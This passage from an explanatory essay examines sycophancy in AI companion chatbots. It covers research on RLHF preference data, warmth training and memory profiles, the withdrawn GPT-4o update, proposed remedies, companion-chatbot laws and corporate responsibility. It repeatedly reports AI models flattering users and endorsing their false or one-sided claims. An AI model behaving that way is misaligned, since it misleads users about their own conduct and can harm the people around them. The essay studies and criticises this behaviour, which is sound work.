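Developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier research that found people tend to choose answers that match the user's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked three large collections of such choices and found that this preference was weak. People chose the answer that agreed more with the user about 59% of the time in two of the collections and just over half the time in the third. The user was often right in these cases, so choosing the more agreeable answer didn't always mean favouring sycophancy.

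The results were less reassuring for questions like Tom's. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two answers. When users had made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' automatic grader marked as wrong, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to capture a range of values, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. So the preference for agreement depends on who rates the answers and what the developers ask them to judge.

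Even a weak preference can have a large effect, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Developers use people's choices to build a scoring system, then train the model to give high-scoring answers. In a simplified version of their analysis, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another. If people prefer the agreeing answer with probability *p*, then:

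odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^β

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time before this training, and people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time.

| Strength of training (β) | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

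These values of β are only illustrative. If people instead preferred corrections 55% of the time, the same training would make agreement rarer. Real scores also vary from answer to answer, so under strong training a few flattering answers with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones.

Some developers use another language model to judge answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 values. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when the criteria favoured the value and in 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The researchers had chosen values likely to show this effect, and randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.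 Still, a company that asks for a supportive companion could unintentionally get a sycophantic one.

### Training for warmth

Companies that make AI companions want them to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training chatbots to sound warmer affects their accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions with known answers, including some about medicine and conspiracy theories.

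On ordinary questions, the warm models gave wrong answers an average of 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, though the paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to about 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad, and someone who confides in a companion is likely to do both.

Training itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the models made about as many mistakes as before, or fewer. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

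The researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, so they were partly training the models to validate people. The experiment therefore doesn't show that kindness has to reduce accuracy. The researchers suggest adding examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but haven't tested this. Their main tests used factual questions, though they also found early signs of the same problem in personal advice.

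### What the companion knows about the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sent 14 models messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase came from information about the user and not just from the extra text.

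In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then had several models give personal advice with and without access to what the students had revealed. A memory profile of the user raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT 5.1, so information about a user doesn't necessarily make a model more agreeable.

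*Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how a typical memory system works. It extracts short notes from old conversations, finds the ones that seem relevant and adds them to the new conversation. A one-sided note about a friend can therefore still affect replies months later.

### Money and return visits

A company that sells subscriptions needs people to keep coming back. In their experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the agreeable chatbot more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. A chatbot can also become agreeable without anyone planning it, if the company keeps whichever version people use most.

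These findings don't show that any company made its chatbot sycophantic to earn more money. Popularity doesn't guarantee profit, as Character.AI's bankruptcy filing shows.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest real example of these pressures is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew within days. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the new version endorsed harmful statements.

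OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked like improvements, including to how it used memory and feedback. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs up. The Decoder reports that this weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that memory made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, and the results looked good. Some expert testers were uneasy about the chatbot's style, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use changes over time.

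The case also shows how quickly a company can change a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. But *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-4o was still considerably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

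In the October 2026 paper by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 14 models tested without a user profile agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.9%, with some Claude models near the low end. However, Anthropic's own classifier had flagged sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's real conversations about relationships that spring. The two studies defined sycophancy differently, and the October paper tested responses to single messages, whereas real users can argue back. The 14 models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have since had successors, so the results don't show how the newest models behave.

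### Would people choose a less agreeable companion?

After the update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training and give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Letting people choose a style would not fully solve the problem, because many would choose the sycophantic one.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a study that accompanied their three-week trial. Five hundred people described a personal situation and briefly discussed it with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The chatbots had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about a third expected by chance.

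People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

Letting users choose a chatbot's style would help some people, since nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two. But it may not help those who most need to hear another view. If Tom wants to hear that he did nothing wrong, he will probably choose the chatbot that tells him so. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice is unlikely to be enough and that developers will have to change the models themselves.

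Each conversation in the experiment lasted only three turns, so people couldn't find out which chatbot's advice worked best. They might also choose differently if an option were labelled "agrees with you whether or not you're right", or if they were calm and choosing a setting for the next year.

### Making companions less agreeable

One simple remedy is to turn the user's claims into questions. Dubois and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, then rewrote each as several versions of a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost no sycophantic answers to the questions. They were more sycophantic in response to statements, and most sycophantic when the user sounded certain.

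The researchers then had a model turn each claim into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Tom could try this himself by asking "Is she being unfair?" instead of saying "I'm convinced she's being unfair." But someone who is convinced may not think to ask, so it would probably work better if the companion rephrased the claim automatically.

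The experiment used single messages written by a language model, and most answers scored low for sycophancy anyway, with a median of 1 out of 15. It also measured whether answers were less flattering but not whether they were better. A companion that rephrased Tom's "I'm convinced I let everyone down" as a neutral question might miss that he was upset.

Developers can also change the training. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of answers that agree with the user, by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the training score into five parts, including one for factual correctness and one for resisting pressure. Their method reduced sycophancy in all five models they tried, by up to 17 points on a type of test they hadn't used in training.

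A companion trained against sycophancy should still change its answer when it gets new evidence, because a stubborn companion would be no better a guide than an agreeable one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that such training can damage a model's ability to do so.

A companion could also prompt users to consider the other person. The agreeable chatbot rarely did this in the live conversations by Cheng and colleagues. But Ibrahim and colleagues list reflective prompts among the measures researchers still need to test. Warnings have so far done little to change how people judge their own conduct.

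Developers need to test any remedy over many conversations, because a test that scores one reply at a time would miss harm that builds up across replies. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* gives the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be sympathetic and plausible, but together they could make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

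Such a test would have to follow the user as well as the chatbot, for instance by comparing two versions of a companion over several months. A test like this would be slow and expensive, and developers may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Tests with simulated users could detect problems sooner, but only in the chatbot's replies.

### What the laws cover

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring people to crisis services. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. They must also take steps to keep the chatbot from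 producing sexual images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue.

New York's law has applied since November 2025. As enacted, it requires companion operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues. The law has no separate rules for minors and doesn't directly regulate emotional dependence.

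China's rules go further. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which five state agencies issued in April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. The Measures forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. They also require providers to intervene when users are at risk, give notice before closing a service, let users copy their data and handle appeals.

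The Chinese draft published in December 2025 also required providers to tell users that they were talking to AI, and it banned the use of manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Such a ban could apply to a companion that pressures Tom into buying an upgrade, but it would less clearly apply to one that seems sincere in taking his side.

The two American laws don't limit sycophancy. The operator could comply with both even if Tom's companion told him every night for a year that his friends were in the wrong. The reminders address the false belief that the companion is human, but Tom already knows it isn't. China's ban on inducing dependence could help indirectly if it leads people to rely less on one adviser. But dependent users may still judge well, and anyone can get bad advice without being dependent.

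A law against unwarranted agreement would be hard to write. A regulator would have to decide when agreement is warranted, and in a quarrel between friends that can mean deciding who was right. Few people would want a government to do that. A law could more easily require companies to test for sycophancy over long periods and publish the results. Users could then compare products, and the government would not have to judge their quarrels.

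### Whose responsibility is it?

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies are morally responsible when their chatbots contribute to harm that the companies could broadly have foreseen. It compares chatbots with novels and video games, since users often know that the character isn't real and play along. But Goethe couldn't change *The Sorrows of Young Werther* for a reader who was becoming suicidal, whereas a chatbot company can see how people use its product and change how it behaves after release. The company therefore has some responsibility, even though it can't control every reply.

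Their examples are suicide and violence. It is harder to extend the argument to worse judgement, because the harm is less certain and Tom makes many of the choices himself. Still, companies now have good evidence that sycophantic chatbots can make people surer that they were in the right, so they can't call that effect unforeseeable. They also choose the chatbot's default behaviour, which many users may never change. But the argument from monitoring has a drawback, because a company that watches more closely for harm also reads more of what people tell it in confidence.

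Adults have a right to comfort, including comfort that isn't good for their judgement. They are free to read flattering horoscopes or ring a friend who always takes their side. If someone has had an awful day and wants half an hour of sympathy, a companion that examined their conduct instead would be tiresome and perhaps unkind. Some people also use companions as fiction and don't take their verdicts seriously.

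This is a strong argument against banning comforting companions, but it doesn't justify selling flattery as impartial advice. Tom can freely choose a sycophantic companion only if he knows that it is one, and in the experiments people often mistook agreement for objectivity. If the companion persuades him not to apologise, his choice also harms his friend, who never agreed to it. The law doesn't usually protect people from each other's bad advisers, so this harm is a better reason for careful design than for a ban.

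A reasonable compromise would separate tone from judgement. Users could make a companion as affectionate, playful or gentle as they liked, and could ask it just to listen. If they asked who was in the wrong, it would by default answer honestly, or say that it had heard only one side. The research on warmth suggests that keeping the two separate would take deliberate training, because changing a companion's tone can also change its answers.

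### Losing a companion

Changing or withdrawing a companion can also hurt people. After China announced its new rules, several large providers restricted or shut down the companions that users had created, while others adjusted theirs but kept them running. Yuan, Wang and colleagues studied 89 posts about these changes on the social network RedNote, and more than 3,000 comments and replies. Some users moved their companions to other services, and some tried to rebuild them on their own computers.

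Many users had saved their conversations, but this didn't necessarily bring back the companion they knew. They also looked for its way of speaking, its attitude towards them and its ability to use their shared history. The right to copy one's data therefore preserves only part of what people value. The researchers studied posts on only one network, so they can't tell how common or lasting this distress was, and they don't claim that the rules forced any particular provider to close its service.

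Making a companion less sycophantic could cause a similar loss. When Replika removed its erotic role-play in 2023, some users felt that their companion had become someone else, although the app and their accounts remained. Users of GPT-4o later campaigned under the slogan "Keep4o" to stop OpenAI from withdrawing it, even though it was more sycophantic than its successor. If Tom's companion began to question him after a year of taking his side, he might feel that he had lost a friend. A company could soften the change by announcing it in advance, explaining the reason, and keeping the companion's memories and manner as far as possible.
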